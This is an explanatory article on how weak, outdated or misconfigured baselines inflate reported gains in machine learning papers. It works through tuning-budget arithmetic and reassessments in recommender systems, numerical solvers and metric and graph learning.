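# Weak and poorly tuned baselines in machine learning comparisons

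## How a weak baseline creates an apparent gain

In machine learning, a baseline is an existing method that researchers run for comparison, to measure what a new method gains. Readers need this comparison to interpret a score. An accuracy of 80% would be a large advance on a problem where earlier methods reach 60%, but a step back where a ten-year-old program reaches 85%. Papers that introduce a method therefore usually list its score in a table with those of the baselines and base their claim on the difference. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on systems that learn from reward, calls the baseline an experimental control, which makes it the equivalent of the untreated group in a drug trial.

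The reported gain is the new method's published score minus the baseline's published score, so lowering the baseline's score by one point increases the gain as much as raising the new method's score by one point. *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that tune the software on which language models run, gives an example. The same optimised program ran 10.6 times faster than a naive first version, but only 2.03 times faster than the version that the search had actually improved on.

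*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) calls the use of weak baselines "baseline nerfing", after the video game term for making a weapon weaker, and lists it under cherry-picking. *AutoTuneBench* calls it "strawman baselines". Both terms suggest that someone weakened the baseline deliberately, but often nobody can show this. A more neutral term is "baseline shortfall", which is the score a baseline would reach if researchers tuned and ran it as carefully as the new method, minus the score they reported for it.

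Most shortfalls in a baseline's performance involve its hyperparameters. A model learns its parameters from data, but researchers must choose its hyperparameters before training starts. These settings include the size of the network and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Theory seldom supplies the best values, so researchers train a model with each of several combinations and keep the one that performs best. Each attempt is a trial, and the tuning budget is the number of trials or the computation spent on them.

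To choose between settings, researchers need data that the model has not trained on. They hold back two portions, a validation set for comparing settings and a test set used only for the final score. The final score needs separate data because the highest of many validation scores is partly due to luck. Bista warns that a researcher who looks at test results and then adjusts the method has turned the test set into a second validation set.

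### Three kinds of weakness

A baseline is under-tuned when too few of its possible settings have been tried. An optimizer is the rule that turns training data into updates of a model's parameters, and many papers have claimed that a new one trains language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the long-standing standard. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) took an AdamW recipe that several of those papers had used as their baseline and changed only the learning rate. Training a model with 100 million parameters became up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of the claimed gains. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best of the new optimizers still trained up to 1.4 times faster on small models, and about 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion parameters.

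A baseline is outdated when a stronger method, or a better score for the same method, is already known. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that 67.1% of the papers analysed include at least one result for which another paper had already recorded a significantly better value. The stronger method need not be newer. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, 2026) used a language model to build simple baselines for 36 prediction tasks. The tasks came from studies that had applied new deep learning methods and appeared in *Nature*, *Science* and Cell-family journals. On 12 of the tasks, the median simple baseline matched or beat the deep learning model.

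A misconfigured baseline has a fault that more search will not fix, such as a bug in the code, the wrong data setting or a poor prompt. OpenAI (2017) published its own implementations of reinforcement learning algorithms so that apparent advances would not come from comparison with "buggy or untuned versions" of older ones. Even a very small fault can reverse a result. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) compared AdamW with an older optimizer, Nesterov momentum, on image classification. Nesterov had the lower test error, 3.8% against 4.1%. After a change to one detail in the last block of the network, Nesterov's error rose to 7.3% and AdamW's to 4.2%. Adding a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first thousand steps, brought Nesterov back to 3.8%. A researcher who left out the warm-up could have honestly reported an advantage of about three percentage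 points for AdamW.

### The arithmetic of unequal tuning

The effect of too little search is easy to calculate. Let S(m, n) be the expected best score of method m after n trials. Suppose the new method gets n trials and the baseline gets k. Then

reported gain = S(new, n) − S(base, k)

fair gain = S(new, n) − S(base, n)

and the reported gain exceeds the fair gain by

S(base, n) − S(base, k),

which is the baseline shortfall. The new method's score has dropped out of the last line. A brilliant idea and a useless one collect the same bonus.

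Suppose two methods are identical, and their scores under randomly chosen settings are spread evenly between 70 and 80. The largest of n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 averages n/(n+1), so the expected best score after n trials is 70 + 10n/(n+1). This is 75.0 for one trial and 79.8 for fifty. A researcher who runs the baseline once and the "new" method fifty times can therefore expect to report a gain of 4.8 points, even though the methods are identical.

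| Trials for the baseline | Expected best score | Shortfall against 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 78.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 79.1 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 79.8 | 0 |

Ten trials remove most of the shortfall in the table because good settings are common there. If only one setting in twenty scored 80 and the others scored 70, ten trials would miss the good setting about 60% of the time. The expected best score would then be 74.0, which is 5.2 points below the expected best from fifty trials. A small tuning budget therefore lowers the score of a hard-to-tune method far more than that of an easy one.

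The example also assumes that each trial measures a setting without noise. Real scores vary with the random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also describes the extreme case, in which a hundred settings are equally good. The best observed score among them will still lie above their true average, and it rises as more settings are tried. Extra trials therefore raise the best score both by finding better settings and by producing luckier measurements. Running the chosen setting again with fresh seeds removes the luck, but it doesn't help a baseline whose good settings nobody tried.

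Unequal budgets do not invalidate a comparison if the baseline had more trials than the new method and still lost. In that case k is larger than n, the shortfall is negative, and the reported gain is conservative. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) states as a rule that when the method with the smaller budget wins, increasing its budget would not change the result, but when the method with the larger budget wins, its advantage may come from the method, the budget or both.

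The habit of reporting scores against tuning budget also comes largely from that paper, although Dodge and colleagues credit Lucic and colleagues (2018) with an earlier version that relied on resampling. Dodge and colleagues proposed that papers plot the expected best validation score after one trial, two trials and so on, which researchers can compute from trials they have already run. Their first test compared logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with a convolutional neural network at sorting sentences by sentiment, with 50 random trials each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy below ten trials. Above that the network led, finishing at 40.5% against 39.8%, so an honest paper could have reported either method as the better one, depending on the number of trials.

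Dodge and colleagues then applied the method to a published comparison of four models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The simplest baseline needed about 2 trials before its expected score matched the published figure, and the paper's new model needed about 20. With a large budget, all four models scored well above their published numbers. Dodge and colleagues took this as a sign that the baselines' budget had been too small. This is an inference, because the original paper had not described its tuning and they had to choose the search ranges themselves.

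Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the 2019 estimate used to draw these curves is too low on average. It in effect redraws trials with replacement, so it can count one trial twice and miss the highest. In a simulation, this bias reversed the ranking of two networks. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, showed that two samples of 25 trials from the same pair of models could lead to opposite conclusions about whether one model ever overtakes the other, and added confidence bands to the curves.

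### Equal settings and equal tuning

Giving every method the same learning rate and other settings is usually unfair, because the best values differ between methods. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters a little at each step, was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, although the two are conceptually similar. Any value used for both is therefore not the best for at least one of them. If the shared value came from tuning the new method, the baseline has in effect had one trial, at a value chosen for a different method. Sharing settings can also put the new method at a disadvantage. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns that copying AdamW's learning rate to an optimizer of another family can make the updates too large or too small.

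Equal tuning means giving each method the same chance to be run at its own best values. Bista describes this standard as a comparable opportunity to perform well. The most detailed current guidance comes from COSEAL, an international network of researchers who study how to select and configure algorithms. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025), written on the network's behalf, recommends that researchers give all methods identical configuration budgets, treat baselines the same way as the method under study, and standardise the other choices in the search, stating a reason for any exception. The goal of these recommendations is to get the best possible performance from every method, including the baselines.

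Anyone can check whether two methods were given the same number of tuning trials, but it is harder to check whether the tuning was equal in other ways. For example, trials can differ in how much computation they use. In the sentiment experiment by Dodge and colleagues, training the network took 39 seconds on a GPU, while training logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on a CPU, so fifty trials of each used very different amounts of computation.

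Search ranges are a worse problem. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* reports a test of AdamW against itself, with 20 trials on each side and two search ranges that both looked reasonable beforehand. The highest learning rate was 25 times the lowest in the narrow range and 4,000 times the lowest in the broad range, which contained all of the narrow one. On a standard image-recognition task, the narrow search typically ended at an error of 23.3% and the broad one at 24.3%, and the narrow search did better on every other task too. The choice of range alone produced an apparent gain of one percentage point on the image task. Eimer and colleagues recommend a range that contains the known default values and is broad enough to include the best ones, but acknowledge that this is difficult without knowledge of the field. The AdamW test shows that a broader range can also give worse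 results when there are few trials.

Leaving a setting out of the search can determine which method appears better. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) repeated a well-known experiment in which Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, lost to simpler optimizers. The original search had varied the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. When Cooper and colleagues also tuned epsilon, a small constant in Adam, the difference nearly disappeared. The first result had been statistically significant, but significance tests account for variation between the runs performed, not for the effect of settings that were never tried.

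Researchers probably cannot equalise experience across methods. Years of use have narrowed the range of sensible settings for popular methods, which helps an old baseline, but the inventors of a new method have often spent months learning its quirks. A count of trials includes neither advantage. Even a familiar baseline can be surprisingly difficult to run well. Language models also depend on the prompt, which Eimer and colleagues describe as hard to optimise automatically but deserving of comparable scrutiny.

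### What a shortfall can and cannot prove about intent

Suppose a reassessment, a study that reruns or rechecks published comparisons under controlled conditions, finds that a baseline's published score was 4.8 points too low. The original researchers may have deliberately tuned the baseline too little. They may have run it with default settings because a deadline was close, or worked on it for weeks without knowing a trick that its regular users take for granted. Any of these could produce the same shortfall, so the shortfall alone does not reveal the cause.

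The literature tends to favor innocent explanations. Cooper and colleagues treat well-intentioned researchers with limited resources as the common case and the gaming of results as the rare one. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example. The experimenters took a freely available version of DQN, a standard algorithm, with settings tuned for another task, and compared it with a simple learner of their own on a simulated moon landing. Their learner looked much better. Then they retuned DQN for the landing task, and its scores rose sharply. It also takes more work to show that a baseline fails than that a new method succeeds, because one good setting is enough to show success, while showing failure requires a wide search for a setting that would work.

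Weak baselines can become common in a field even if no one is dishonest. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* argues that the least careful experiments take the least effort and tend to produce the most impressive results. If reviewers and readers favour large gains, they will also favour weak baselines, even if no one intends it.

Proof of motive would have to come from outside the results table, for instance from logs of a better baseline run that the researchers left out of the paper. Such records rarely become public. When Dodge and colleagues checked 50 random papers from a leading 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best settings found, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. In most of those papers, a reader could not work out how much tuning the baseline had received or why.

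## Choosing and tuning baselines: recommender systems

The baselines in a fair comparison should include simple and older methods as well as recent ones, because a complicated new method is worth using only if it beats them. Each baseline needs its own search over the hyperparameters that affect it most. The researcher should then compare its score with the best published score for the same method on the same data. If the baseline falls well short, something in the set-up is probably wrong.

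Research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, songs or products, contains well-documented failures at each of these steps. Most involve two old families of methods, matrix factorization and nearest neighbours.

A recommender's data form a large table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty, because most people have rated only a few films. Matrix factorization fills the gaps by giving every user u a list of d numbers, p(u), and every item i a list of the same length, q(i). The predicted rating is

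rating(u, i) = p₁(u)q₁(i) + p₂(u)q₂(i) + … + p_d(u)q_d(i)

One position in the lists might stand for horror, so that high values there for both a user and a film raise the predicted rating. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them to reduce the squared error on the known ratings, with a penalty on large numbers to keep the model from memorising the data. The main hyperparameters are the length d (the embedding size), the strength of the penalty and the learning rate. A Bayesian version draws many plausible sets of numbers and averages their predictions, which leaves fewer settings to tune.

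Nearest-neighbour methods are even simpler. The item-based version measures how similar two items are by comparing the users who chose them, then recommends the items most similar to those a person already likes. Researchers still have to tune it by choosing the number of neighbours, the similarity formula, and how much to discount similarities based on only a few shared users.

### Five years of progress on MovieLens 10M

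MovieLens 10M is a public collection of ten million film ratings. In the usual test, a method trains on a random 90% of the ratings and predicts the other 10%. Its score is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, so lower is better. Over about five years, papers at leading conferences reported a steady fall in this error, and all the new methods clearly beat matrix factorization.

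Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, reran the older methods and got very different scores.

| Method | Published score | Score in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, ordinary training | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorization | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| Bayesian version with the date of each rating | – | 0.7587 |
| Bayesian version with dates and viewing histories | – | 0.7485 |
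| Best newer method | 0.7634 | – |

When the metric is an error, lower values are better, so the signs in the shortfall formula flip. The best newer method's reported gain over Bayesian matrix factorization was 0.8197 − 0.7634 = 0.0563. The baseline's shortfall was 0.8197 − 0.7633 = 0.0564, which accounts for the entire gain.

The last two reruns use extensions that competitors had developed about a decade earlier. The model with the best score, 0.7485, used information about which films each user had rated in the test portion, though not the ratings themselves, following the convention of an earlier contest. Removing this information made the results slightly worse. The version that adds only dates did not use it, and at 0.7587 it still beat every newer method.

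A reader who knew these methods could have spotted the problem without running any experiments. The two published scores for ordinary matrix factorization, 0.8256 and 0.803, are for essentially the same method under two names. A third paper reported 0.7830 for the same model trained with a different algorithm. Bayesian training had been the best way to train the model on another film dataset, but it ranked near the bottom on this one.

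The rerun needed only a small search. For ordinary matrix factorization, Rendle and colleagues set aside 5% of the training data for validation and tried all eight combinations of four penalties and two learning rates. For the Bayesian version, they kept the software's default starting values and increased the embedding size and the number of samples. But the eight combinations came from settings that had worked before, and the team knew the methods well, since Rendle had written the software and Koren had invented one of the extensions. Without that knowledge, another team could have run far more trials in the wrong range and done worse.

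The earlier papers had followed normal good practice by searching over hyperparameters, using public data and often reporting standard deviations. One gave a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for Bayesian matrix factorization, and the correction of 0.0564 was about 140 times as large. Like the significance test in the Adam experiment, this standard deviation reflects only the variation between repeated runs of one set-up, so it could not reveal poor settings. Rerunning the original code would not have revealed them either, because it would have reproduced the same poor score.

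### What the Netflix Prize adds

The Netflix Prize shows how much work good tuning can take. From 2006 to 2009, Netflix ran a contest to predict its users' film ratings with 10% less error than its own system. Entrants predicted ratings that Netflix kept secret, and a public leaderboard showed their error on half of these, the quiz set.

In 2007, a Netflix Prize participant reported an error of 0.9094 on the quiz set for plain matrix factorization. Researchers eventually reduced the error of the same basic model to 0.8985. Even the top teams published different scores for it, of 0.9088, 0.9028 and 0.8998. The improvement of 0.0109 was large for the contest, in which the leading entries, which combined many models, took a year to go from 0.8712 to 0.8616.

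Rendle and colleagues attribute the difference between the two datasets to incentives. The contest rewarded a low error by any method, so people kept improving old methods. A paper needs something new, so a better score for a ten-year-old method is hard to publish. They conclude that authors should compare their methods on standard benchmarks where many people have already tuned the older ones, instead of running as many baselines as possible from scratch. This is sensible where such a benchmark exists, but they acknowledge that most recommendation tasks do not have one. For those tasks, authors still have to tune the baselines themselves.

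### Neural methods against tuned older ones

Many services mainly need to pick a short list of items to show, a task known as top-n recommendation, rather than to predict ratings. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, examined neural methods for this task, extending their smaller 2019 study. They searched six conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 26 relevant papers. They could reproduce the set-up of 12 with the original code and public data. For 10 of the other 14, the authors never replied to emails.

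For each of the 12 papers, the study kept the original data, test procedure and measures of accuracy, and added a standard set of older methods as baselines. The simplest recommended the most popular items to everyone. The others included nearest neighbours, random walks between linked users and items, matrix factorization and linear models. An automatic search tried 50 settings for each baseline, 15 of them at random and the rest guided by earlier results. The study fitted 41,000 models and took the equivalent of 253 days on one machine.

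Simple, long-known methods such as nearest neighbours outperformed eight of the 12 neural methods. Adding matrix factorization and linear models to the baselines raised the number to 11. The exception, Mult-VAE, was clearly better than the older methods on only one dataset. One of the linear models, EASE, dates from 2019, too late for the original papers to use it, but the result for the first eight does not depend on it.

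Some of the 11 methods still won some comparisons. The oldest, CDL, lost to simple methods on three of its four datasets but won on the fourth, a small one with very little data per user. Others needed a lot of computation for little benefit. DMF took almost five days to train on a dataset of a million film ratings, while a form of matrix factorization that beat it on every measure took four minutes.

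The original papers partly show why the baselines were so weak. One used default settings for some of its baselines, another copied settings from earlier papers without tuning them for its own data, and a third gave every baseline an embedding size of 64. Weak comparisons also spread from paper to paper. A 2017 method called NCF became a baseline for most later neural recommenders even though it had not consistently beaten older methods, so outperforming it was little evidence of progress.

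### Did the retuning favour the baselines?

The study gave each baseline 50 tuning trials but ran 11 of the 12 neural methods with the settings from their original papers. This can look unfair to the neural methods. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reply that they used the same data and test procedures as those papers, so the published settings were the best the inventors had found.

This answer is reasonable, since inventors have every reason to tune their own method well, but it is incomplete, because they may have been able to run only a few trials of a slow model. The study also changed how long the neural methods trained. Several of the original programs picked the training length that gave the best test score, which is a form of cheating even when accidental. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues rightly chose the length on validation data instead, but as a result some methods ran with settings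 that had been chosen under a different stopping rule.

The twelfth method, SpectralCF, did get a new hyperparameter search. It had done well on only one dataset, for which the SpectralCF paper supplied its own training-test split, and that split did not look random. On a new random split, after retuning, it did worse even than recommending the most popular items.

Rendle and colleagues similarly concede that the newer methods might also improve on MovieLens with more careful tuning, which they say would be further evidence that experiments are hard to run well. Both reassessments therefore show that the published comparisons had not established an advantage for the new methods, but they do not show how well those methods could perform at their best.

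In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) tested neural recommenders designed to infer what a person wants at the moment, such as a gift or something to browse. They found 13 recent papers in leading outlets and got the code to run for five, published between 2020 and 2024. After they tried 35 to 50 settings for each baseline, each of the five models was less accurate than at least one traditional method.

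Shehzad and colleagues also left the new models at their published settings and accept that more tuning might improve them. Another research group had already tuned one of these models, DGCF. The comparison on Gowalla, a dataset of places that people visited, uses recall, the share of a user's held-out items that appear among the top 20 recommendations. With its published settings, DGCF reached 0.133, well below the 0.179 reported in its paper. With the other group's settings it reached 0.173, still below the 0.183 of a tuned random-walk method.

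Complex recommenders can still help. Shehzad and colleagues themselves cite a study in which neural methods that use the graph of users and items outperformed well-tuned traditional ones. The two critical studies of top-n recommendation share two authors and much of their method, so they are not fully independent, but a separate team led by Rendle reached the same conclusion about NCF.

### The cost of a fixed embedding size

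One of the five intent-aware papers, which introduced the KGIN model, set the embedding size to 64 for every model "for a fair comparison", instead of tuning the size for each one. The other four papers also fixed the size for most or all of their baselines, at values as low as 32.

The MovieLens reruns show that a baseline's embedding size can change the outcome of a comparison. Ordinary matrix factorization scored 0.7756 with an embedding size of 64 and 0.7720 with 512, where lower is better. One of the newer methods had a published score of 0.7754, which would have narrowly beaten the baseline at 64 but lost to it at 512.

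On the largest dataset in the KGIN paper, which covers fashion purchases, item-based nearest neighbours reached a recall of 0.122. KGIN reached 0.102 when Shehzad and colleagues ran it, and the KGIN paper reported 0.114. KGIN took over 32 hours to train, while nearest neighbours took less than three minutes to prepare.

### A conference track for checking results

In response to such findings, the field's main conference, RecSys, opened a track in 2020 for papers that reproduce earlier work. This gave researchers a place to publish a better score for an old method. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, surveyed the track's first six years. It grew from two papers in 2020 to 22 in 2025, for a total of 51. It grew partly because from 2023 it also accepted datasets, software and papers on methodology. By 2025, more than half of its papers did not centre on repeating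 earlier work. In 2026 the organisers narrowed the track to reproductions and shared resources, and asked that reproductions offer new insights.

Said and Bellogín conclude that the track has made experiments more transparent but has done little to change how people run them. Its papers rely on the same few datasets and measures as the rest of the field. Replications often add methods to the comparison, which helps with missing baselines. Tuning remains uneven, since some papers describe their hyperparameter search while others use a software package's default settings or omit the details. The survey covers only this track, so it cannot show whether baselines have improved elsewhere in the field.

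### Simple baselines that nobody ran

A well-tuned set of baselines can still leave out the method that would have won. Finding that method takes work that reviewers rarely have time for, and Ellington and colleagues tested whether a language model could do it for them. On each of their 36 scientific prediction tasks, the model wrote one program per attempt, with 30 minutes to run it and no pretrained networks. The study measured how much of the deep learning model's advantage each program recovered:

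share recovered = (baseline − trivial) / (deep model − trivial)

Here "trivial" is the score of a rule that needs no real model, such as always giving the most common answer. If the trivial rule scores 50, the deep model 90 and the new baseline 88, the baseline has recovered 38 of the deep model's 40-point gain over the trivial rule, or 95%. The median across the 36 tasks was 95.5%. The mean was lower, at 85.7%, because the baselines recovered less than half of the gain on six tasks.

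These figures are better for screening published models than for judging them. Ellington and colleagues compared the baselines with published scores and did not rerun the deep models. The language model often had access to the score it had to match, though not to the test answers. Not all the baselines were simple, since 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used a neural network library. Still, a run takes only half an hour, so authors could try one before they submit a paper. A baseline that matches their model would give them good reason to re-examine it.

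Weak baselines can be common when the strongest baselines come from another discipline. Physicists and engineers have spent decades developing programs to solve the partial differential equations that describe the flow of air or water. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for papers up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve such equations faster. Of the 76 they found that claimed to beat a standard solver, they judged that 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

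They required each comparison to hold either accuracy or running time equal, and to use a standard solver that is efficient for the equation in question. The first requirement matters because dividing space into fewer, larger cells makes a standard solver less accurate but can make it many times faster. Many papers timed a solver at high accuracy against a less accurate neural network.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In seven, the standard solver beat the machine learning method. One claimed 12-fold speedup became a slowdown of 35 to 500 times. In the most cited paper, the machine learning method was still faster, but its speedup fell from about 1,000 times to seven. The ten comparisons were skewed towards well-known papers with simpler equations, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field. Across the 76 papers, those with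 strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements, so a very large speedup is a reason to check the baseline first.

McGreivy and Hakim suggest that papers explain in a separate passage how the authors chose each baseline and why it is an efficient method for the problem. Authors who are unsure should ask a specialist in the older methods and state their uncertainty in the paper.

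## Matching the set-up and checking copied scores: metric and graph learning

A comparison with a well-tuned baseline is still misleading if the new method runs on a stronger network, or if the baseline's score comes from an old paper with a different set-up. Both problems were common in metric learning, which trains a program to place similar items close together.

In image search, a network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as a position in space, and the search returns the pictures whose positions are nearest to the query's. On CUB200, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs, researchers train a method on 100 species and test it on 100 others. The usual score is the percentage of test photographs whose nearest neighbour shows the same species.

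Most new methods in the field change the loss, the formula whose value training tries to reduce. The two classic losses both date from 2006. The contrastive loss looks at pairs of items:

loss = distance, if the items belong together

loss = max(0, m − distance), if they do not

It pulls matching items together and pushes others apart until they are at least m, the margin, away from each other. The triplet loss instead compares an item, the anchor, with one match and one non-match:

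loss = max(0, distance to match − distance to non-match + m)

Suppose the match is 0.5 away and the non-match 0.7. With a margin of 0.1 the loss is zero, because the non-match is farther away by more than the margin. With a margin of 1 the loss is 0.8, so training keeps adjusting the model for a triplet that is already in the right order.

### A better network can pass for a better loss

Metric learning usually starts from a network already trained to recognise everyday objects, and some of these networks are much better starting points than others. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, measured several on CUB200 before any metric training. GoogLeNet scored 41.1 and ResNet50 scored 48.7. A researcher who ran a new loss on ResNet50 and compared it with older GoogLeNet results would start 7.6 points ahead. According to Musgrave and colleagues, a widely cited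 2017 paper made this kind of comparison and claimed huge gains.

Smaller differences are harder to spot. The code for a 2019 paper froze some of the network's internal settings during training, which the paper did not mention. According to a comment in the code, freezing them added two points on CUB200. Other papers described a simple way of cropping the training images, but their code used a more sophisticated one.

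### Fourteen methods under one protocol

Musgrave and colleagues then reran 13 losses, plus one combination of a loss with a "miner" (a rule for picking the most useful pairs to train on). All used the same network, image processing and batch size (the number of images in each training step). Each method got 50 rounds of Bayesian search, in which earlier results guide the choice of the next settings. In every round, they split the training classes into four parts and trained four models, each validated on a different part. They then trained each method ten times with its best settings and averaged the test scores.

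The table shows some of the results, which come from combining the four models' embeddings. Cars196 contains photographs of cars, and Stanford Online Products contains photographs from online shops.

| Method | CUB200 | Cars196 | Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network before metric training | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive (2006) | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet (2006) | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
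| CosFace (2018) | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace (2019) | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP (2019) | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

Many papers had reported scores more than double those of the contrastive loss and nearly 50% higher than those of the triplet loss. In the rerun, the contrastive loss scored highest on CUB200. CosFace beat it by 3.7 points on Cars196 and ArcFace by 3.1 points on Online Products, relative gains of between 4% and 5%. These differences are well outside the 95% confidence intervals, which were at most about half a point either way for these methods. Musgrave and colleagues describe progress since 2006 as roughly flat, which fits CUB200 better than the other two datasets.

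### Where the low scores came from

Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low baseline scores to *Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding* (Song, Xiang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced a rival loss, the lifted structure loss. The paper's version of the contrastive loss used only 64 of the 8,128 possible pairs in each batch of 128 images. Its triplet loss used 40 triplets from each batch of 120 images and a margin of 1, while Musgrave and colleagues found that a margin of about 0.1 tends to work best for triplets.

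The small number of pairs was deliberate in the original paper, where Song and colleagues argued that existing methods wasted most of each batch and proposed a loss that used all the pairs. But the comparison could not separate the effect of the new formula from that of the extra pairs, and later papers copied the scores as if they showed what the older losses could do.

The copied scores for the contrastive loss were 26.4 on CUB200 and 21.7 on Cars196. They came from training GoogLeNet, which scores 41.1 and 33.9 before any metric training, so the training had apparently made the network much worse. A reader could have found the problem without rerunning the method, as with the MovieLens scores that Rendle and colleagues corrected.

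*Hard-Aware Deeply Cascaded Embedding* (2016) includes results showing that its own copied baseline was weak. Its main comparison on Cars196 lists the copied 21.7 against 73.7 for the new method. In another table, the researchers' own run of the contrastive loss, using every pair in the batch, scored 56.0. Concentrating on the hardest pairs raised this to 67.6. The new method's gain was 52.0 points over the copied score, 17.7 over the contrastive loss with all pairs and 6.1 over the version with hard pairs. Part of the last gain may come from embedding size, because the new method used 384 numbers per image and the baselines used 128.

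The old scores remained in use after the 2020 reassessment. *Contrastive Bayesian Analysis for Deep Metric Learning* (2022) still lists 26.4 and 21.7 for the contrastive loss, with an embedding size of 128, next to newer methods that mostly use 512.

### Limits of the rerun

Musgrave and colleagues gave all 14 methods the same batch size, 32, instead of tuning it for each method. This put FastAP at a disadvantage, probably because its loss is based on the ranking of images within a batch, and a small batch contains few images to rank. When they repeated the CUB200 experiment with a batch size of 256, FastAP caught up with the other methods, whose scores hardly changed.

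They did not report the same check for the other two datasets, where it could matter more. CosFace and ArcFace are classification losses, which compare each image with a learned reference point for its class, so they need few other images in the batch. Musgrave later co-wrote a larger study of these choices, *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models* (Berton, Musgrave and Masone, 2025), which found that contrastive-type losses improve greatly with larger batches and overtake classification losses at a batch size of about 256 to 512. The choice of loss made little difference on CUB200 and Cars196, where results were noisy. Some of ArcFace's lead on Online Products in 2020 may therefore have come from the small batches, although the later study used a newer network, DINOv2, and its results may not apply to the 2020 comparison.

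The 2025 study also shows that sharing one learning rate across all parameters can greatly reduce accuracy. Classification losses have their own learned parameters, for which the best learning rate was around 1, compared with 0.000001 for the rest of the network. Using the lower rate for both often reduced accuracy by more than 10%. Musgrave and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2020 by tuning the rate for the loss parameters separately.

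Newer losses can still bring gains under a careful protocol. In *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning*, DeMoor and Prevost (2024) tested their own loss and several others in a similar way, with 50 rounds of search for each. On CUB200, their loss scored 69.6, compared with 66.3 for the contrastive loss and 66.5 for HIST, a loss published in 2022. On Cars196, CosFace scored highest, at 90.1, ahead of both their loss and HIST. DeMoor and Prevost trained all the losses with their own recipe, which may have helped their method.

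### Does tuning on the test set matter?

Musgrave and colleagues also criticised the field for not using validation data. Most papers chose their settings by test score, and many checked the test score repeatedly during training and reported the highest. DeMoor and Prevost found in 2024 that most papers still tuned on the test set. They reported that tuning their own method this way raised its score from 71.8 to 72.6 on CUB200, from 90.7 to 91.2 on Cars196 and from 81.6 to 81.9 on Online Products.

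A much larger experiment also found small effects from tuning on the test set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. In each run they tried 30 random settings, then compared the test scores of the setting that did best on the validation data and the setting that did best on the test data. The difference was 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a standard image task, and mostly 1 to 1.5 points on two smaller tasks. On the image tasks, the same setting did best on both the validation and test data in more than 40% of runs.

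Rankings hardly changed when every model was tuned on the test set. The order was the same on three of the five tasks, and on the other two a single pair of nearly equal models swapped places. This is reassuring only if all the methods in a table had the same advantage. A new method tuned on test data gains an unfair advantage of about a point over a baseline tuned on validation data, which is enough to produce many of the improvements that papers report.

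The experiment included no metric learning tasks, in which the test classes are absent from training and validation scores may be a poorer guide to test scores. It also covered one random search at a time, whereas researchers reuse the same test set for years and tend to publish the best results. Still, the effects it measured were around one point, while the copied contrastive score on Cars196 was at least 34 points too low. Bad baselines probably exaggerated progress in metric learning far more than test-set tuning did.

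### Checking a score against the literature

Copying a score saves computation, and it can be fairer than a careless rerun if the original researchers tuned the method well. Before copying one, authors should check that the data split, input features, network and measure match their own. They should then look for better published scores for the same method, which is tedious by hand when results are scattered over hundreds of papers.

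*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* automates the search for methods that learn from networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other. A language model reads the tables in published papers and sorts the scores by dataset and method. By October 2026, the leaderboard had collected 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers. Only 16.8% of individual results were outdated, meaning significantly worse than an earlier published score for the same method, but 67.1% of papers had at least one outdated result. The share of papers is higher because most papers report many results. If each result had an independent 16.8% chance of being outdated, a paper with six results would have a 67% chance of including at least one.

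To judge how much an outdated score matters, the leaderboard's analysis compares it with the best score by any method on the dataset:

share of gap closed = |published score − best earlier score for the same method| / |published score − best score for any method|

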